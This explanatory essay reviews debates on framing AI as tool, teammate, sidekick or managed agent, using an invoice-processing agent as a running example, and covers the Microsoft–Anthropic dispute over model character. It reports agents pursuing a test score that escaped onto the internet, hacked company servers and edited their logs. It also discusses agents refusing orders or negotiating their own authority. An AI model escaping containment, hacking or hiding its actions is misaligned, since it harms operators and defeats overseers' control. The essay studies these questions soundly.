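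The papers differ more on authority. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* holds that a teammate must have agency, including the authority to act when and how it "desires". It cites a survey in which most respondents thought autonomous robots should be able to refuse orders that break certain rules of engagement. *AI as Teammate or Tool?* (Samu, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI for decision support, concludes that current systems remain largely passive and that an active teammate would need to negotiate authority with people as the work goes on.

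For invoices, negotiable authority would be a weakness. A criminal impersonating the dairy could write that the chief executive had approved the new account and that deliveries would stop without payment tonight. If the agent's limits can be changed through conversation, this message might change them. A day's delay might cost the wholesaler £10, while paying at once risks an average loss of £180, even if the chance of fraud is only 1 per cent. The agent should therefore hold the payment and tell people, whatever the message contains.

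In an aircraft or an operating theatre, waiting may be the most dangerous choice, and fixed limits could stop a system from acting when nobody else can. The case for letting an agent's authority change therefore depends mainly on how much harm a delay would do. A delay would usually do less harm in office work, such as handling an invoice.

### Who argues what

The *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published a set of essays on this question, *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* (2025), in its June 2026 issue. Specialists had already argued about it in *Tools or Teammates?* (2023), in which James McCarthy asked a group of human factors researchers for their views. McCarthy himself considered automation under human supervision a tool. He would begin to see a system as a teammate if it could both handle new problems and coordinate with people.

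Nancy Cooke of Arizona State University defended calling machines "teammates", by which she meant members with distinct roles in an interdependent team. She compared machine teammates to members of another species and said the term does not mean the machine is humanlike or in control. Joseph Lyons agreed that machines can be teammates of a different kind from people, but thought many of today's machines are tools that are sometimes "teammate-like".

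Christopher Miller, of the company Smart Information Flow Technologies, pointed out that Cooke's definition might cover a lever, because a lever has a different role from its user and serves the same goal. He would reserve "teammate" for machines that behave in complex and independent ways. He also saw a practical reason for researchers to allow the word, because users regularly treat such machines as teammates anyway. That is a good reason to study the behaviour but a poor reason to encourage it, since people also regularly accept an AI's wrong answers.

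Michael Rayo of Ohio State University argued that "tool" is a dangerous word too, because it hides how a machine's output changes the way people think. A list of 200 "matched" invoices, for example, suggests there is nothing to look for. Rayo prefers to design the joint activity, meaning everything people and machines do together to complete the task. Stephen Gilbert of Iowa State University found neither label helpful. In his view, people need an accurate idea of what an agent can do for them and to them, and of what it is currently doing and assuming.

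Gilbert's advice would help the wholesaler most directly. A buyer who knows that the agent checks orders against deliveries, but never checks whether the person who placed an order still works there, knows what else to check. Calling the agent a "tool" or a "teammate" would leave that out. Nobody in the discussion argued for tools alone, which is unsurprising in a group devoted to human-AI-robot teaming.

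### The sidekick

Bruni, Freiman and Riddle (2023), in *Beyond the Tool vs. Teammate Debate*, found the debate "quite sterile" for people who build systems. They propose designing AI as a sidekick, modelled on characters such as Batman's butler, Alfred. A sidekick does some of the work and makes the rest easier. It learns the user's preferences, anticipates their needs and stays out of the way.

From more than a dozen projects, mostly for the American military, they drew six design principles. A sidekick should

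1. automate whatever doesn't need a human brain;
2. fit the user's way of working, and let the user switch its help off;
3. be reliable and open, and know its limits;
4. collect feedback and learn from it;
5. prefer simplicity to cleverness;
6. show each user the information that suits their knowledge and task.

One prototype, ALFRED, searched hundreds of thousands of documents in the background for Army intelligence analysts. Another, CHEWBACCA, showed junior aircraft mechanics step-by-step instructions through augmented reality glasses.

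These principles are more specific than "be a teammate", and several would suit the invoice agent. Its morning screen could show ten held payments instead of 200 lines. But learning preferences is risky when the preferences are bad. If the finance manager always approves changed bank details without ringing the supplier, a sidekick that adapts to the manager would stop flagging the changes. Discretion can also conflict with openness about problems, and the principles do not rank one above the other.

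A sidekick also has one hero, while the agent serves a buyer, a warehouse and a finance manager who may want different things. Bruni and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only pairs of one person and one system in high-pressure settings. They describe prototypes but do not report whether people worked better with these than with tools designed another way. "Sidekick" is also a trademark of Aptima, the company where two of the three researchers worked.

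### The animal and its handler

In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, the philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) compares some AI systems to working dogs. He is concerned with autonomous systems whose reasoning people cannot inspect, especially in war and medicine. He wants the people who use them to think of themselves as "handlers" instead of "users". A handler cannot read a dog's mind or predict everything it will do, but can learn its abilities and habits, and is still responsible for taking it into a crowd.

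The comparison helps to separate two kinds of trust. Wood draws on research by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who distinguish performance trust (whether something is capable and reliable) from moral trust (whether it is sincere and ethical). A targeting system that often declines to strike may score worse on reliability because its designers built in protections for civilians. The wholesaler could misjudge its agent in a similar way if it measured the share of invoices paid on time, because an agent that promptly paid the fraudster would score better than one that held the payment.

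The comparison has two flaws that matter for a night shift. A handler usually works beside the dog and can call it back, but the finance manager is asleep while the agent works. A dog's character also changes slowly, so months of training together remain useful, whereas a software company can replace the model behind an agent in one evening, and what the manager learned about the old model may not apply to the new one. Wood accepts that the analogy is imperfect and treats it as a starting point from which people might come to see such systems as collaborators.

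Wood also claims that the handler's role makes responsibility clear and traceable. The role does identify a person, but that person may be the wrong one, or only one of several. If the agent's supplier changed the model without warning, blaming the handler would create another moral crumple zone. Wood thinks simple guidelines, without a handler, are often enough where mistakes do little harm, and much invoice processing would qualify.

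### The manager of agents

In another model, the person manages a staff of agents. O'Donnell reports that Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released tools for managing teams of agents between April and June 2026. The manager sets goals and limits, then reviews the results. This fits overnight work, because managers already delegate to people they cannot watch.

But the number of agents can grow much faster than the time the manager has to check their work. If the wholesaler runs five agents for five branches, 1,000 processed invoices are waiting each morning. At half a minute each, checking them all takes more than eight hours. If the manager instead checks 50 at random, any given fraudulent invoice has a 1 in 20 chance of being among them. The usual solution is to review only the invoices that the agents flag as doubtful, but that would miss the ice cream invoice, because it matched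 its order.

Managers of people face the same problem, but their staff can be fired. With agents, the wholesaler has to get the same protection in other ways, such as spending limits, a second system that checks the first and a delay before payments go out.

Much of this marketing aims to sell agents as replacements for people, which the economist Daron Acemoglu told O'Donnell is "a losing proposition". He said companies should design agents to improve what people can do. O'Donnell also describes a Stanford study of 1,500 workers in 104 jobs, in which workers often did not want AI to do the tasks that technical experts thought most suitable for it. For example, sales representatives did not want an agent to verify customers' credit ratings. Workers may be protecting their jobs, but they may also know which routine-looking tasks call for judgement. The wholesaler could ask its clerks which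 invoices they worry about before it writes the agent's rules.

### Three questions in one label

In November 2026, ten researchers presented *Beyond the Dichotomy of Tool vs. Teammate*, a conceptual paper with no new experiment, at the BritCHI conference in London. They argue that the debate mixes up three questions. *Tool or Team-Mate?*, a summary by RC Trust, a research centre where two of them work, explains their three perspectives. The functional perspective covers what a system does and how independently. The experiential perspective covers how people perceive and treat it. The normative perspective covers what role it should have, how much control people should keep and who is accountable.

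This distinction resolves much of the disagreement between Cooke and Etzioni. Cooke describes interdependent work, which is functional, while Etzioni warns about how people will see the AI, which is experiential. The wholesaler can satisfy both by building an agent that coordinates with three departments and has no human name, face or small talk. The fact that an agent does a clerk's work, or that staff talk about it as a clerk, doesn't show that it should be allowed to approve payments, though people often argue as if it did.

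Some definitions mix these perspectives. Berretta and colleagues quote an influential one by O'Neill and colleagues, under which a human-autonomy team exists only if people recognise the AI as a team member. The agent could then stop being a teammate because the wholesaler hired a sceptical buyer, even though the software and the work stayed the same. A designer would do better to record the coordination and the buyer's opinion of the agent separately.

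The disagreement over who should have authority remains. Samu and colleagues want people and AI to negotiate it during the work, while Shneiderman wants people to keep the final say. Both positions are normative, but calling them that does not settle which is better.

The three perspectives are also hard to keep apart in practice. RC Trust observes that a system that communicates naturally and makes suggestions unprompted may lead people to treat it as a social partner, whatever its official role. Its functions would then change how people experience it. If they also check its work less, it gains real independence that nobody decided to give it. For example, the wholesaler's policy might still require a person to approve every large payment, even though that person no longer reads them.

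### Should companies train models to act like people?

Although the wholesaler chooses the agent's limits, the company that trains the underlying model chooses its character. Microsoft and Anthropic disagreed publicly about that choice in September 2026. On 14 September, Microsoft's AI division published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes it as a 37-page document meant to keep people in control of very powerful AI and to guide the company's models from 2027.

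Two days later the division's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, criticised Anthropic directly. Suleyman (2026), in *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, states flatly that AIs are not conscious and do not feel or suffer. His target is the constitution that Anthropic uses to train Claude. He quotes passages that encourage Claude to "embrace certain human-like qualities" and that describe its moral status and consciousness as "deeply uncertain". He makes three objections to this approach:

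- The reasoning is circular, because Anthropic trains Claude on speculation about its inner life and then takes Claude's similar remarks as a sign that it may have one.
- The training makes Claude imitate human traits, so that it appears to have a self, desires and a wellbeing to protect.
- Consciousness is probably biological, so calling the question uncertain gives a misleading impression of balance.

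Suleyman's underlying fear is that people may be unable to control a highly capable system that believes it has rights. To show what agents can already do, he describes an incident involving about 1,200 OpenAI agents told only to maximise their score on a test. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages, broke out onto the internet, and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and OpenAI's own servers. He then asks readers to imagine that the agents had also believed they were unjustly imprisoned.

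The incident is strong evidence that capable agents need better containment. It gives little reason to reject humanlike training, because by Suleyman's own account the agents were pursuing a score and did not believe they had rights. Researchers could test his fear by training two copies of a model, one with the passages about moral status and one without, and comparing how often each resists correction.

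### The case for a character with values

Anthropic sets out its position in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which replaced a simpler list of principles, such as choosing the least racist or sexist response (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*). Askell and colleagues consider building a model with no values of its own that only conforms to instructions or to a document. They grant that such a model might be less likely to resist human oversight, but argue that if it ever stopped conforming, it would have no other reason to behave well. They also worry that training a model to be obedient and indifferent could affect its behaviour in unintended ways, and they would rather stay close to human character, which people understand, than create an unfamiliar kind of mind.

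Anthropic therefore chose a middle course. It tries to give Claude good values while asking it to put human oversight first. Claude may refuse to help with something it judges wrong, even if Anthropic asks, but should not use deception or sabotage. The constitution calls this being a "conscientious objector". *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Suleyman thinks the phrase carries too much historical and legal meaning.

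Suppose the wholesaler's finance director asks the agent to move an invoice into last year's accounts to improve the profit figure. A purely obedient agent would do it unless a rule forbade it. An agent with some commitment to honesty might refuse even without a rule, but it might also refuse a legitimate correction and leave the accounts wrong. The wholesaler would want it to refuse openly and tell a second person, so that someone could overrule a mistaken refusal.

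Suleyman is right that Claude's remarks about its own consciousness prove nothing, since training shaped them. A model's trained denials would prove nothing either. But Askell and colleagues make the same point and write that they do not treat Claude's reports as evidence of consciousness, so their uncertainty has to rest on other grounds. The constitution does credit several Claude models among its contributors, which gives some support to Suleyman's charge of circularity, which he describes as "an epistemic hall of mirrors".

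### The case for a system that never presents itself as a person

Neither company wants a machine that passes for human, but Suleyman also thinks a model should not present itself as having an inner life at all. He thinks it should remain a system that follows instructions and pursues goals that people set. Users could then judge its work without wondering whether they were hurting it. A company would also find it harder to win sympathy for its product or to excuse a failure as the product's own choice.

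Much of this is compatible with giving a model values. The invoice agent can refuse to falsify the accounts by citing the accounting rules, without adding that the request made it uncomfortable. OpenAI has described a similar compromise for ChatGPT, in which it is warm but doesn't suggest that it has an inner life. But companies do not always keep to one approach. In September 2026, TechRadar's *View your relationship to the user as one of equals* reported on an OpenAI persona that was given that instruction and also told to feel no obligation to be subservient.

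Suleyman and Anthropic differ most clearly on how to act when nobody can settle whether a model is conscious. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company does not know, according to eWeek's *Microsoft CEO Claude Consciousness Speculation ‘Dangerous’*. Training models to deny that they suffer would hide a serious harm if they can suffer, while training them to wonder about it may mislead millions of users if they cannot. Microsoft and Anthropic also have commercial interests here. Microsoft is an investor in Anthropic, but Constantin notes that in June Suleyman said Microsoft wanted to "eliminate" what it pays for Anthropic's models. He was still pressing his argument in December, as TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* shows.

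### Words for what an agent does

People also disagree about the language used to describe AI. Hurley (2026), in *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI*, recounts that the writer Dwarkesh Patel described the agents in the OpenAI incident as a series of "civilizations", and that the neuroscientist Anil Seth called the account "dangerously misleading". In 2026 the Associated Press, whose style rules many newsrooms follow, took a similar view to Seth's. It told journalists to avoid language that gives AI human characteristics, in a new rule that begins "Artificial intelligence systems do not think, feel, want or understand" (quoted in Ford, 2026, *What should AI be to us?*).

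Goedecke (2026), in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, defends describing agents in human terms because it helps predict what they will do. Some of OpenAI's agents made sacrifices for the group, and others argued or refused to cooperate, which is easier to expect from something humanlike than from a program. Goedecke compares such language to saying that Amazon "wants" something, which does not imply that a company has feelings. The argument is reasonable, but he chose his examples after the agents had acted. Human comparisons also often fail, since a person who could find an obscure software bug would rarely assign it to a vice-president.

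Weatherby (2026), in *These Things Are Computers. Stop Talking About Them Like They're Human*, is stricter than Goedecke but still allows harmless habits, such as calling a chatbot "you". He objects to language that makes AI models sound like villains and so distorts how people regulate them. A journalist can usually avoid such language by reporting what the AI did. "The agents edited their logs" is as alarming as "the agents wanted to hide", and anyone with the logs can check whether it is true.

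The wholesaler could apply the same principle to the agent's morning report. The agent could write "I could not confirm the dairy's new bank account, so I held the payment" instead of "I was worried about the dairy", which claims a feeling and leaves out the reason. The finance manager would then know whom to ring. The more specific wording also keeps the word "I", which made an AI's expressions of doubt more effective in the experiment on medical questions.
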